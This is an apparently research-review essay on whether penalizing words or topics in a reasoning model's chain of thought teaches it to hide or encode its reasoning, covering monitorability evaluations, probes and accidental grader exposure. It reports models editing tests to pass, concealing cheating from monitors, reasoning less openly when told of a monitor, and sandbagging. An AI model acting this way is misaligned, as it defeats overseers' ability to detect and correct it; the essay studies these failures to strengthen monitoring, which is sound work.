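A ban on swearing could lead a model to encode a complicated plan only if all four claims hold. If each had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 6%. The 50% figure is invented, but it shows how moderate doubt about each claim can make all four unlikely to hold together. A simple harmful act doesn't require the fourth claim if the model can carry it out without planning in writing, because the model then only has to leave the subject out of its reasoning.

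### What a ban on swearing could teach

The best evidence for a general rule is the experiment with names, in which the model used initials and nicknames for people whose names had carried no penalty. But a name matters to the answer, while a swear word usually doesn't. A model that can't write "James" still has to keep track of James, so training favours a stand-in that identifies him. If it can't write "damn" in "damn, I forgot to carry the 1", it can simply drop the word. The more trivial the ban, the less practice the model gets in encoding, so we would expect a ban on swearing to teach it to avoid the banned words rather than encode them.

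The rule a model learns about what to avoid can also be narrow or broad. Suppose a developer penalizes ten swear words. The model could learn to avoid swear words, to write politely, or to leave out anything its readers would disapprove of. All three rules remove the ten words and earn the same reward, but only the third would affect what the model writes about sabotage. The third is also the hardest to learn from this training, because the model would have to connect swearing and sabotage as things people disapprove of. Roger's password experiment doesn't directly support this kind of generalization to a new subject, because every string in it that the model seemed to group together had itself been penalized.

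A ban might instead strengthen the model's general control over the wording of its reasoning, which it could then use for any purpose. Most reasoning models have had little such control. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions about its reasoning only 5% of the time. One such instruction was to reason about a genetics problem without writing "chromosome". In an online discussion of the study, one of the researchers offered two hypotheses for why some earlier Claude models had more control than recent ones. The developer may have put pressure on the earlier models' reasoning in training, or the later models may have gone through more reinforcement learning, which lowered control in the study's tests. If the first hypothesis is right, pressure applied for one purpose left a model better at reshaping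 its reasoning for others.

Another result from the same project suggests that the habit might not carry over. OpenAI describes an automated search for prompts that would make models follow instructions about their reasoning more often. The search raised compliance with the instructions it used, but the gains carried over poorly to new types of instruction, such as leaving out the spaces between words. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so this is only weak evidence about what a penalty in training would do.

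Models' control over their reasoning has since risen sharply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three models on chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. The increase appeared across all eight types of instruction, as we would expect if Astra has gained a general ability rather than separate habits. OpenAI is still looking for the cause, but it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning. A model can therefore gain this kind of control without a string penalty, so finding it is not evidence that a past ban caused it.

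### Penalizing the harmful reasoning itself

A developer who penalizes talk of cheating is directly penalizing harmful reasoning, so the habit doesn't have to carry over from a harmless ban. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) describes a March 2025 OpenAI experiment that applied this kind of penalty.

The researchers trained a model to repair small codebases in which some of the automatic tests failed, and rewarded it when every test passed. The prompt told the model not to change the tests, but nothing prevented it. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the tests as the model had left them but failed at least one of the original tests. This definition misses other ways to cheat, but they inspected the solutions and found that editing the tests was the exploit the model learned most easily.

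The monitor was GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which read only the chain of thought and looked for signs of cheating. In the comparison run, the monitor did not affect the reward. In the other run, the model earned the reward only if the tests passed and the monitor did not flag its reasoning.

| Outcome | Tests only | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions | Fewer | More |
| Cheating | Rose steadily | Less common, but still frequent |
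| Share of cheating that the monitor caught | Nearly all by halfway through training | Almost none |

Undetected cheating can rise even when total cheating falls. Suppose, with invented figures, that cheating falls from 80 to 40 attempts in every hundred and the share the monitor catches falls from 95% to 2%. The number of undetected attempts then rises from 4 to about 39.

The pressure seemed to help early in training, when the model under pressure produced more honest solutions than the model trained on the tests alone and cheated no more often. The researchers also used the monitor as a filter, drawing up to 32 solutions to each problem and keeping the first one it accepted. From about a quarter of the way through training, the share of problems that ended with an accepted cheat rose quickly for the model trained under pressure but stayed low for the other model. A drawback of the filter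 was that, midway through training, it often rejected all 32 of the other model's solutions. But that model's reasoning still showed whether a solution was a cheat or honest work, which was no longer true of the model trained under pressure.

This result shows obfuscation but not encoding. In a printed example, the model considers a few ways to fix the problem and some files it might look at, then edits a test so that it passes trivially. The reasoning contains no odd word or symbol that could stand for the plan. Editing a test is simple enough that the model could have decided to do it without writing anything down. Baker and colleagues say that the model did not explicitly reason about these hacks, and they expect more complex hacks to be much harder to carry out without explicit reasoning.

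The monitor also judged meaning, so leaving the subject out was easier than rewording it. The same was true for the model that learned to skip steps in solving equations. A ban on swear words usually relies on a list, and a model can avoid the listed words without changing what it reasons about. The OpenAI experiment therefore shows what can happen when a developer penalizes talk of cheating, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of a ban on swearing.

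### Cheating can spread while the reasoning stays open

Skaf and colleagues support their concern by citing a 2024 finding that reward hacking can generalize across tasks, meaning that a model that learns to exploit flawed scoring on some tasks may also do so on others. Concealment might generalize in the same way.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) later tested whether reward hacking leads to broader misbehaviour. It fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking in code and compared it with a version that had not learned to hack. Neither model gave any misaligned answers by the paper's main measure. But on the same test questions, an internal feature that the paper associates with a toxic persona was more active in the model that had learned to hack. The paper treats this as suggestive evidence that the feature could give early warning of misalignment.

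These findings concern a model's actions rather than whether its reasoning conceals them. When a new task has a flaw in its scoring, the model may also be able to recognize the opportunity from the prompt or files. Nothing in a new task would show that a string had been penalized in training, so concealment would have to continue as a habit or come from some other motive.

Cheating can also spread widely without concealment. Baker and colleagues monitored a frontier model during training and found that two ways of avoiding the tests had spread to nearly every training environment. The model often still wrote that it was going to cheat. A monitor that read its reasoning along with its actions caught 95% of these cases, compared with 60% for one that saw only the actions. All of these environments were part of training, where cheating earned reward, so this is not transfer to new tasks. Concealment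 may generalize too, but evidence that reward hacking does is not enough to show it.

### Habit and strategy

A model that hides its reasoning when no penalty applies may be acting from habit or pursuing a strategy. Only a strategy requires the model to recognize that a monitor may be reading and that hiding would serve some aim.

String penalties can create habits that reach beyond the penalized text. The names experiment shows this for new strings, and feedback spillover shows it for a part of the response that the penalty doesn't cover. In both cases, though, the affected text closely resembled the penalized text. Habits also depend on cues. A model that has learned to drop swear words does so where it would otherwise have sworn, such as after noticing a mistake. A plan to disable a safeguard may contain no such point, in which case the habit would affect it only if the model had learned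 a much broader cue, such as "this would look bad".

A model could also hide a harmful plan without first learning to do so from a harmless ban. In one of OpenAI's tests, researchers instructed Astra to attack a decoy system. When the prompt didn't mention monitoring, a chain-of-thought monitor caught every successful attack. When the prompt said a monitor was present, the monitor caught substantially fewer, even though nobody had asked Astra to evade it. The researchers had to order the attacks because Astra rarely attacked unprompted, so the test shows how its reasoning changes when it is told about a monitor, but not how often it would misbehave.

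OpenAI also noticed that in one set of coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary good practice, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often described it openly as getting around a restriction. Astra's wording resembles the spillover experiment, where "answer" replaced "ground truth". OpenAI calls the wording mildly euphemistic and does not take it as clear evidence of deliberate obfuscation. If OpenAI is right that its training put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, such euphemisms can arise without a string penalty.

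### Reasoning that a task requires

A model may be unable to form a complicated plan without writing it down, which is the main reason to doubt that it could hide one. Emmons and colleagues (2025) made this argument, and *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) summarizes and tests it. In most earlier cases where monitoring failed, the model could have reached its answer without a chain of thought, so the written reasoning might have been a justification for an answer the network had already computed. Emmons and colleagues argued that when a model needs its chain of thought, a monitor can read what matters there, and they measured perfect or nearly perfect monitorability on such tasks.

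If that holds in general, it is a problem for the fourth claim whether or not a plan needs writing. A model can leave a plan out of its reasoning if the plan is simple enough to form without writing, so it doesn't need an encoding. Any other plan has to appear in the text, where it is hard to disguise.

Bürger and colleagues found a gap in this argument. A task may require written reasoning even though the particular thing that a monitor is looking for does not. They distinguish four levels, with a medical diagnosis as the example and the patient's age as the factor that the monitor has to detect:

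| Level | What the model needs to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The case is easy enough to diagnose at once |
| 1 | Something, but perhaps nothing about age | It converts laboratory values in writing, then takes age into account in a single step |
| 2 | Reasoning that age affects throughout | Age tilts many small judgements along the way |
| 3 | A run of consecutive steps mainly about age | It has to work out at length what the patient's age implies |

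To find out whether monitoring fails above level 0, they gave Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, difficult cases of thyroid disease with ten possible diagnoses. They kept only the cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain of thought. They then removed one fact from the patient's record and measured how much less often the model was right. The smallest share of correct answers that must have depended on that fact is

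R = (p_with − p_without) / p_with

where p_with is the chance of a correct answer when the record includes the fact and p_without the chance when it does not. If the model is right 50% of the time with the patient's sex in the record and 40% without it, R is 0.2, so sex must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. An informative chain of thought should then name sex as a reason in at least a fifth of them.

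On average, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never included either as a reason. The model needed to write out a chain of thought to reach these answers, so it was not just justifying a choice it had already made.

The researchers then tested whether the fact had influenced only the final answer and not the reasoning. They took reasoning that the model had written without the fact, restored the fact to the record, and had the model answer from the old reasoning. The answers shifted by only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the written reasoning, which depended on the patient's sex without saying so. This puts these failures at level 2 or above.

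Nobody had penalized the model for mentioning sex, and the researchers don't know why it didn't mention it. But the result bears on which kinds of harm a required chain of thought would reveal. A model that favours one company's products could let that preference influence dozens of small judgements in a long report without ever mentioning it. A plan to get through a series of safeguards would need reasoning about each one, which is closer to level 3. Bürger and colleagues think Emmons and colleagues very likely tested level 3, and expect monitoring to work there if the sequence of dedicated steps is long enough.

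The paper's hypothesis has three exceptions: direct pressure on the chain of thought during training, strong control over the chain of thought, and illegible reasoning. A string penalty is direct pressure, so the hypothesis doesn't cover a model trained with one. The paper's experiments used harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters.

Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026) found a similar limit in a study of deceptive behaviour. They trained models on documents about monitoring, and concealment was weaker where the reasoning directly served the harmful act.

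### Can models reason in ciphers?

A model could escape the dilemma by writing out every step of a plan in a form that only it can read. Ciphers are useful for studying this ability because they can preserve a text's full content while making it unreadable without the key.

Reading a cipher is easier to test than reasoning in one. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) disguised tasks with two kinds of substitution, one reversible and one not. Across four datasets, six models did slightly but consistently better on the reversible version, and the paper found signs inside the networks that they were decoding the text. A model that can partly decode its input has one of the skills it would need to read its own coded notes, but to reason in the code it would also have to write correct new steps in it.

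*Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs* tested frontier models on problems while restricting how they could write their reasoning, and found that restricted reasoning was better than none. So reasoning can remain useful when a model has to change its form. But the new form may not hide anything. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra solves a physics problem in alternating capital and small letters, which anyone can still read.

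In *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, a researcher trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) on 7,500 mathematics problems and directly rewarded unreadable reasoning. The reward combined correct answers with another language model's score for how little the reasoning looked like ordinary mathematics or English. The researcher also told the model in the prompt that its reasoning need not make sense to people.

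The model learned to fool a weak version of the rater while still writing ordinary, readable reasoning. Against a stronger version, it wrote unreadable text that did little to help it solve the problems. This didn't change even after ten times the training it had needed to fool the weak rater, and the longest unreadable runs never came close to the accuracy of very short readable ones. As in the coin-flip runs that stalled, the model apparently never came across an example that was both disguised and useful.

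The researcher advises taking this negative result "with a big grain of salt", because the model was weak and the training small in scale. One commenter predicted that a model would have to be ten to a thousand times larger to develop reasoning that was both unreadable and useful. Schulz and colleagues trained a much larger model that did devise a usable code, but only for coin flips and on request. Even so, a reward for being unreadable pushes a model towards a cipher much harder than a ban on swearing would, so if the reward produces no useful code, the ban is unlikely to produce one as a side effect.

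OpenAI tested whether Astra could hide complex reasoning by instructing it to solve a mathematics problem in secret while doing a software task. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so that it would need written reasoning. Astra could solve them, but a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions detected the extra work every time. The monitor had instructions to look for unrelated mathematics, which made detection easier than it would be if nobody knew what the model might be hiding. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't conceal reasoning that a task requires.

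That protection covers fewer tasks as models learn to do more without writing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how difficult a mathematics problem Astra could solve without a chain of thought. It expresses difficulty as a length of time and put Astra's limit at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may therefore be able to form, without writing, some plans that Sol would have had to write out. A model that habitually leaves the subject out of its chain of thought can keep such a plan from a monitor without using a cipher. A ban on words is much more likely to teach a model that habit than to teach it a cipher.

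## What would transfer mean for monitoring after deployment?

A developer might penalize "hack" and "cheat" in a model's reasoning during training, then scan its reasoning after release for those two words and thirty others, such as "bypass" and "tamper". How much the developer can conclude from a scan that finds nothing depends on what the model learned from the penalty.

If the model memorized substitutions for the two penalized words, the developer can repair the filter by reading a sample of traces, noticing that the model now writes "h4ck", and adding that string to the list. The filter still works for the other thirty words, which carried no penalty, so the developer only has to find stand-ins for two words. The repair works less well when a stand-in is a common string, since a filter that looks for "J" instead of "James" will also flag every middle initial J.

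If the model learned a rule for disguising talk of cheating, it will also rarely write "bypass" and "tamper", even if those words were never penalized. Adding each substitute to the monitor's word list as people find it won't help the monitor catch substitutes for words that nobody has yet noticed the model disguising.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of runs on some task involve cheating, and that before the penalty the filter found a match in 90% of those runs and in 2% of honest ones. A run without a match then had about a 1% chance of involving cheating. If the rule cuts the filter's detection rate from 90% to 10%, that chance rises to about 9%, so the developer learns almost nothing from finding no match. A match still raises the chance of cheating from 10% to 36%, compared with 83% before the penalty.

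The experiment with names suggests an outcome between these two, since the model replaced held-out names only some of the time.

### Monitors that read for meaning

A language model given the original story can easily work out who S and A are in "S left before A moved the briefcase". Most of the other stand-ins that Skaf and colleagues found are just as easy to read, so encodings that get past a word filter don't necessarily defeat monitoring in general.

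A monitor that sees only the chain of thought may still lack the context to tell whether "S" is Sharon or Simon. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the OpenAI paper that introduced the company's monitorability evaluations, reports a preliminary finding that could help. Asking models follow-up questions, and giving the monitor the reasoning they wrote in reply, improved monitoring in many of the test environments. When a trace is full of initials, the obvious follow-up question is who each one stands for.

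| What the model does | Original word filter | Filter with known stand-ins added | Language model that reads the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed stand-in for each penalized word | Misses the penalized words | Works | Usually works |
| Shortens or respells any word of that kind | Misses unpenalized words too | Misses new words | Usually works |
| Uses a private code | Misses it | Catches only the code words already found | May fail |
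| Leaves the subject out | Misses it | Misses it | Fails unless other steps give it away |

Leaving the subject out is the most serious of these for a developer with a capable monitor. In OpenAI's coding experiment and the spillover experiment with a judge, a model that assessed meaning applied the penalty, and the trained models mostly stopped mentioning what they were doing. Replacing a word filter with a language model therefore solves the problem of initials only if training did not also penalize the content that the language model is meant to detect.

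### Checks before release

A developer can find out what a penalty did more easily than an outside researcher can, because the developer has the list of penalized strings and can keep earlier checkpoints.

The easiest check to prepare is a set of held-out strings. Before training, the developer picks perhaps a fifth of the list at random and leaves those strings out of the penalty. Random selection matters because strings the developer forgot to penalize are likely to be unusual. After training, the developer gives the model problems that call for the held-out strings but none of the penalized ones. If the model avoids the held-out strings more than a model trained without the penalty does, no word list for that class is safe to rely on. If people read 300 traces and find no substitute for a held-out string, they can be about 95% confident that the model uses one in fewer than 1% of similar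 traces, but they have learned nothing about other classes of words.

A developer that finds stand-ins can swap one for another and test whether this changes the model's answer. If the answer changes as predicted, the stand-ins are worth translating. If nothing changes, even a perfect translation might not reveal how the model reached its answer, so the developer needs to look at the model's actions or internal activations.

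Comparing checkpoints from before and after the penalty can show whether a monitor has become less effective. The developer should run the same monitor on the same tasks for both checkpoints and count misbehaviour by examining the model's actions. Without that count, the developer could mistake a drop in alerts for a drop in misbehaviour. In OpenAI's coding experiment, alerts fell much further than cheating did.

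The earlier checkpoint can also help measure the steganographic gap, because it is a reader of similar ability that never learned a code under the penalty. Both comparisons still need the control run without the penalty.

### How OpenAI scores monitorability

Guan and colleagues built three kinds of evaluation. Intervention evaluations add something to the prompt, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours answer D, and the monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether this influenced the model. Process evaluations use problems with hard-to-guess answers and only a few known routes to a solution. When the model answers correctly, the monitor looks for one of those routes in the model's reasoning. Outcome-property evaluations test whether the monitor detects behaviour that the researchers can establish without the reasoning. For example, a model must have cheated if it passes tests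 that no honest program could pass.

The score is the product of two rates:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. The score is the product of the two, so a monitor that catches 90% of cheating runs and passes 95% of honest ones scores 0.855. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. For process evaluations, the researchers set TNR to 1, because a model that gets the answer wrong may still have used a valid method and made an arithmetic error.

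Unlike accuracy, this score does not depend on how common the behaviour is. It is therefore suitable for comparing checkpoints, since a penalty can change how often a model cheats as well as how openly it writes about cheating. But a monitor with a high score can still be impractical. If one run in a thousand involves cheating, the monitor that scores 0.855 raises about 55 false alarms for each case it catches.

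A high score is also little evidence that a word filter would work. In most of the tests, the monitor was GPT-5 Thinking, which could presumably read initials as easily as full names. A model that abbreviated every name could keep its score while a filter that searched for full names found nothing.

Intervention evaluations have an extra difficulty because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. Suppose the model picks D in 40% of runs without the hint and in 80% with it. The hint must then have caused at least half of the D answers in the runs that included it. This share is the R that Bürger and colleagues calculated for their thyroid cases. Guan and colleagues give the monitor a perfect sensitivity score if it flags at least that share of the D answers, regardless of which ones it flags.

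That rule gives the monitor the benefit of the doubt, as Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning to Be Monitored*. They prove that the monitor's recall on answers the hint really caused must lie between

max(0, (t + R − 1) / R) and min(1, t / R)

where t is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags. In the example, R is 0.5. A monitor that flags half of the D answers gets a perfect 1 from the upper bound, which is the measure Guan and colleagues use. The lower bound is zero, because all its alerts might fall on answers that the model would have given anyway. If the model never picks D without the hint, R is 1 and the two bounds are equal. Fu and colleagues note that OpenAI researchers published equivalent bounds in October 2026.

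Chance can distort the score too. If a hint has no effect and the model picks D 30% of the time, an estimate of the hint's effect from 30 responses with the hint and 30 without will typically be off by about 12 percentage points. The original method kept every problem with an estimated effect above zero, so it kept about half the problems where the hint did nothing. The OpenAI researchers correct this in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) by using 60% of the responses to decide whether a problem shows a clear effect and the rest to calculate the score.

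The correction removed a false alarm from the training of one frontier model. The model had almost stopped sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), so the monitor was looking for a motive behind ordinary mistakes, and monitorability on a sandbagging test seemed to fall. A developer comparing checkpoints from before and after a penalty could easily make the same error, since penalizing talk of a behaviour may also make the behaviour rarer.

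### What an average can miss

Guan and colleagues tested whether their evaluations would detect a model trained to obscure its reasoning. They used models about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, in a realistic training setup with many kinds of tasks.

In one run, researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Monitorability dropped sharply, at first mainly because the model wrote much less. Later, the length levelled off but monitorability kept falling, and some chains of thought consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel". The researchers think these words are unlikely to be a code, though they can't fully rule it out.

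In another run, Guan and colleagues penalized reasoning that mentioned any of three topics, including reward hacking. This is closer to a string penalty, although it covered topics instead of listed strings. Monitorability fell slightly in only one of the 13 evaluations, the one with impossible coding tasks. They take this as a possible sign that narrow pressure does not teach a model to obscure its reasoning everywhere. This result is some of the best evidence against broad transfer, because the training was much more varied than training on stories about briefcases. But they suspect the effect was small because the topics rarely came up in training, so the model may have received little pressure to generalize from.

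The same run shows why a developer should look at each evaluation separately. If one score out of 13 falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the others stay the same, the average falls by only 0.03. A developer might attribute that to noise, even if the score that fell was the one most relevant to its product.

Longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor, so a penalty that shortens the reasoning can lower the monitorability score without teaching the model to disguise anything. Comparing checkpoints with reasoning of similar length would help separate the effect of length from the effect of disguise. Guan and colleagues found that developers could sometimes improve monitorability at about the same ability by using a smaller model that reasons for longer, though this takes more compute.

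A test of how well models control their wording cannot replace these evaluations. Van Deventer and colleagues compared such control with results on six of OpenAI's monitorability evaluations across 12 models. The correlation depended on which instruction the model had to follow and which evaluation they used. The large increase in control that OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra is therefore not enough to determine how much harder Astra is to monitor.

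Other developers have begun to use OpenAI's method. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model of similar size, and finds that Beam matches it on the process tasks and on one type of hint. This comparison helps customers choose between models, but learning what a penalty did to Beam's reasoning would require comparing Beam with its own earlier checkpoints.

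### When graders see the reasoning by accident

A developer can unintentionally put pressure on a model's reasoning if the program or model that grades its responses also receives the chain of thought. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes several such cases in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. According to Redwood, Anthropic disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to graders in about 8% of training episodes. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in far fewer episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Graders had also received the reasoning of the earlier Opus 4, apparently because the company had no clear policy against it.

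Accidentally showing a grader the model's reasoning differs from penalizing chosen strings, because the grader may ignore the reasoning or lower the reward for something that nobody chose to penalize. The developer then has no list of penalized strings from which to hold some out, but it can compare the kinds of task that the error affected with those that it did not. A reader of Redwood's post quotes a passage that limits the error to using graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and engineering environments, and wonders whether the model controls its reasoning differently on software tasks. A difference would suggest that the exposure had a local effect. No difference could mean either that the exposure did nothing or that its effect spread to all kinds of task.

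Redwood estimates that checking 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have revealed the 8% error, if the person checking knew what to look for. The chance that 100 random episodes include none of the affected 8% is about one in 4,000. For the smaller error, which Redwood puts at under 0.01% of samples, the same check would have had at most about a 1% chance of finding it. Redwood also suggests a larger-scale test, in which the developer alters the chain of thought in many stored episodes, leaves everything else unchanged, and looks for changes in the reward larger than the grader's normal variation.

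Guan and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that OpenAI aims to avoid applying strong optimization pressure directly to chains of thought. The words "strong" and "directly" limit this commitment and leave open how much harm weak or indirect pressure could do. OpenAI's similar statement about Astra leaves the same question open. The company will also publish monitorability results for new frontier reasoning models as long as this kind of monitoring remains important to its safety strategy, and it has added them to the system cards of several older models.

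Redwood Research's later review of accidental grading gives a reason to worry about weak pressure. Suppose a model mentions a misaligned goal, such as seeking power, in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. Over a long training run, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. Its monitorability score wouldn't change, because the evaluations cover hints, theorems and rigged tests, where the model almost always writes as it did before.

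Small effects on the reasoning add up over long training. Redwood estimates that if the reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth of the variation in reward, measured in standard deviations, then training changes the reasoning about as much as one ten-thousandth as many episodes with a grader that scores only the reasoning. By that estimate, a hundred million episodes would have about the same effect as ten thousand with that grader. Redwood offers this as a rough rule and adds that some properties of the reasoning may change much faster than others.

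Rare disclosures are also hard to count. If a model mentions the goal in 0.1% of traces before training and 0.01% after it, 10,000 traces from each checkpoint would contain about ten mentions before training and one after. A few hundred traces from either checkpoint would probably contain none. Searching a very large sample for such statements would be much more likely to reveal the change than a general score would.

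Redwood thinks that if such a model tried to do damage, its reasoning would probably still reveal the attempt. The greater loss would be evidence about the model's goals, which the developer could have used to correct that model or future ones. In its post about Anthropic, Redwood guesses that this sort of training mostly makes a model less inclined to write down thoughts it doesn't need to, without making it much better at hiding reasoning that a task requires.

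Keeping graders away from the reasoning would not remove every source of pressure on it. Redwood thinks feedback spillover may matter more than small amounts of accidental grading. Using separate models and changing the updates only partly remedy spillover. A model trained on an earlier model's outputs may also inherit that model's habits of leaving things out.

### Looking inside the model

When a model stops writing something down, its activations may still contain it. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train on those activations to predict, for example, whether the model is cheating. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the case if the total exceeds a threshold.

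*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, presented at ICML 2026, tests probes on models that have learned to fool a text monitor. The researchers trained open models on programming problems that could be solved honestly and on a largest-island puzzle that rewarded only cheating. The reward combined the task with the monitor's verdict, and the models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat. Linear probes on the activations at the reasoning tokens kept high recall, meaning they still caught a large share of the cheating. A useful monitor also needs a low false-positive rate, because a probe that flagged every run would have perfect recall.

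A probe may depend on the text more than it seems to. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* measures how well probes detect sandbagging, sycophancy and bias after the words that reveal the behaviour are removed. Removing them lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The researchers also trained models that misbehave without ever putting it into words, and on those the sandbagging probe scored 51, compared with 89 in the ordinary test.

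The two results may not conflict. A model that rigs a test has to work out how to do it, and its context contains the files and instructions that make cheating possible, so the probe has plenty to detect even when the stated reasoning is innocent. A slight bias may leave much weaker signs. Applying the text-removal procedure to the cheating models would show how much of the probes' recall depends on clues in the text.

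Probes could also help when the visible tokens contain no reasoning. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), models answered questions that required adding two facts, with filler tokens between the question and the answer. The researchers could read the first fact from the activations early in the filler, the second fact later, and the sum just before the answer. Each was a single token that they could name in advance. A long plan would be harder to recover, and the researchers leave open whether the method would work on a model trained to spread out its computation to avoid detection.

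Anthropic already uses internal evidence of this kind. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes rare episodes in which early versions of the model took forbidden actions. Features the company associates with concealment were active in those episodes, even where the written reasoning left the model's intent unclear. In *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Transformer reports that internal analysis found the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without stating it. Anthropic says its later model Mythos 5 also reasons about being graded without always verbalizing it. None of this shows that the accidental grading caused these omissions. Models that never had such an error can also leave things out. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a study of open models, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the misleading hint in 11.8% of the cases where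 it influenced the answer.

Simpler methods are worth using alongside probes. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues collected nine tasks on which a GPT-5.2 monitor does poorly with unfamiliar data. Probes and an analysis of word frequencies often did better. The word-frequency analysis learns from labelled examples which words matter, so it could pick up a new habit, such as writing "answer" for "ground truth", if people had labelled enough traces from the trained model. But the comparison covers only tasks on which the language model was already weak, so it doesn't show that counting words generally works better than having a language model read the text.

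Whatever the developer finds with a probe, using the probe as a penalty is risky. *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that training against a deception probe in a coding environment can teach models to evade the probe.

### Training a model to be monitored

A developer could reward a model for disclosing what influenced its answer instead of penalizing what it writes. Fu and colleagues tried this in *Learning to Be Monitored*. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in one added element: a relevant fact, a suggested answer, pressure to underperform, or an incentive to deceive. They trained three models of 4 to 24 billion parameters to explain the role of that element in their reasoning, using a different method for each trained version.

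For supervised fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the model received extra guidance on how to describe the added element and wrote sample responses. The trained copy learned to produce those responses without the guidance. In on-policy self-distillation, the trained model wrote its own responses, and the frozen copy, with the guidance, supplied the token probabilities that it should imitate in its reasoning. The third method was reinforcement learning, with a reward based on whether the model did what the added element pushed it towards and whether its reasoning said so:

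| | Reasoning attributes the choice to the added element | Reasoning does not |
|---|---|---|
| Model does what the element encourages | +4 | −2 |
| Model does not | −2 | 0 |

Fu and colleagues tested each trained model with three monitors on 12 tasks not used in training, which gave 27 combinations of model, method and monitor. The average score rose in all 27 with the upper bound on sensitivity, and in 26 with the lower bound. The gains ranged from almost nothing to about 30 points. The largest came from reinforcement learning on Mistral Small, whose score with one monitor rose from 46 to 76 out of 100, or from 37 to 62 with the lower bound. The two bounds sometimes gave different results on individual tasks. In one case, the score rose by 12 points with the upper bound and fell by 6 with the lower bound.

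In one printed example, an app claims to protect privacy but collects user data. According to the prompt, the app may get fewer downloads unless the model advertises privacy. Before training, the model wrote that it had to refuse to deceive people, then recommended advertising privacy anyway. After training, its reasoning linked that recommendation to the pressure for downloads, and all three monitors detected the influence every time. The training made the deception easier to detect, but the recommendation was just as misleading as before.

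The reward table shows a more serious problem. On a prompt that encourages deception, a model that deceives and admits it in its reasoning gets a reward of 4, while one that stays honest and never commits to deceiving gets 0. If a model tries both, training reinforces the deception. A developer would have to add a reward for honest behaviour before using this method on a product, and that reward might again give the model a reason to hide what it is doing.

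The method also puts direct pressure on the chain of thought, though towards disclosure. A model could learn to mention whatever stands out in the prompt, whether or not it mattered. Fu and colleagues caution that a higher score does not prove that the reasoning has become more faithful. They used only one random seed for training and did not test models instructed to conceal their reasoning or evade a monitor. They also did not first train the models with a string penalty, so it is unclear whether the method could undo an encoding a model had already learned. A researcher could test this by applying the method to a model that writes "S" for "Sharon" and counting how often the full name comes back.
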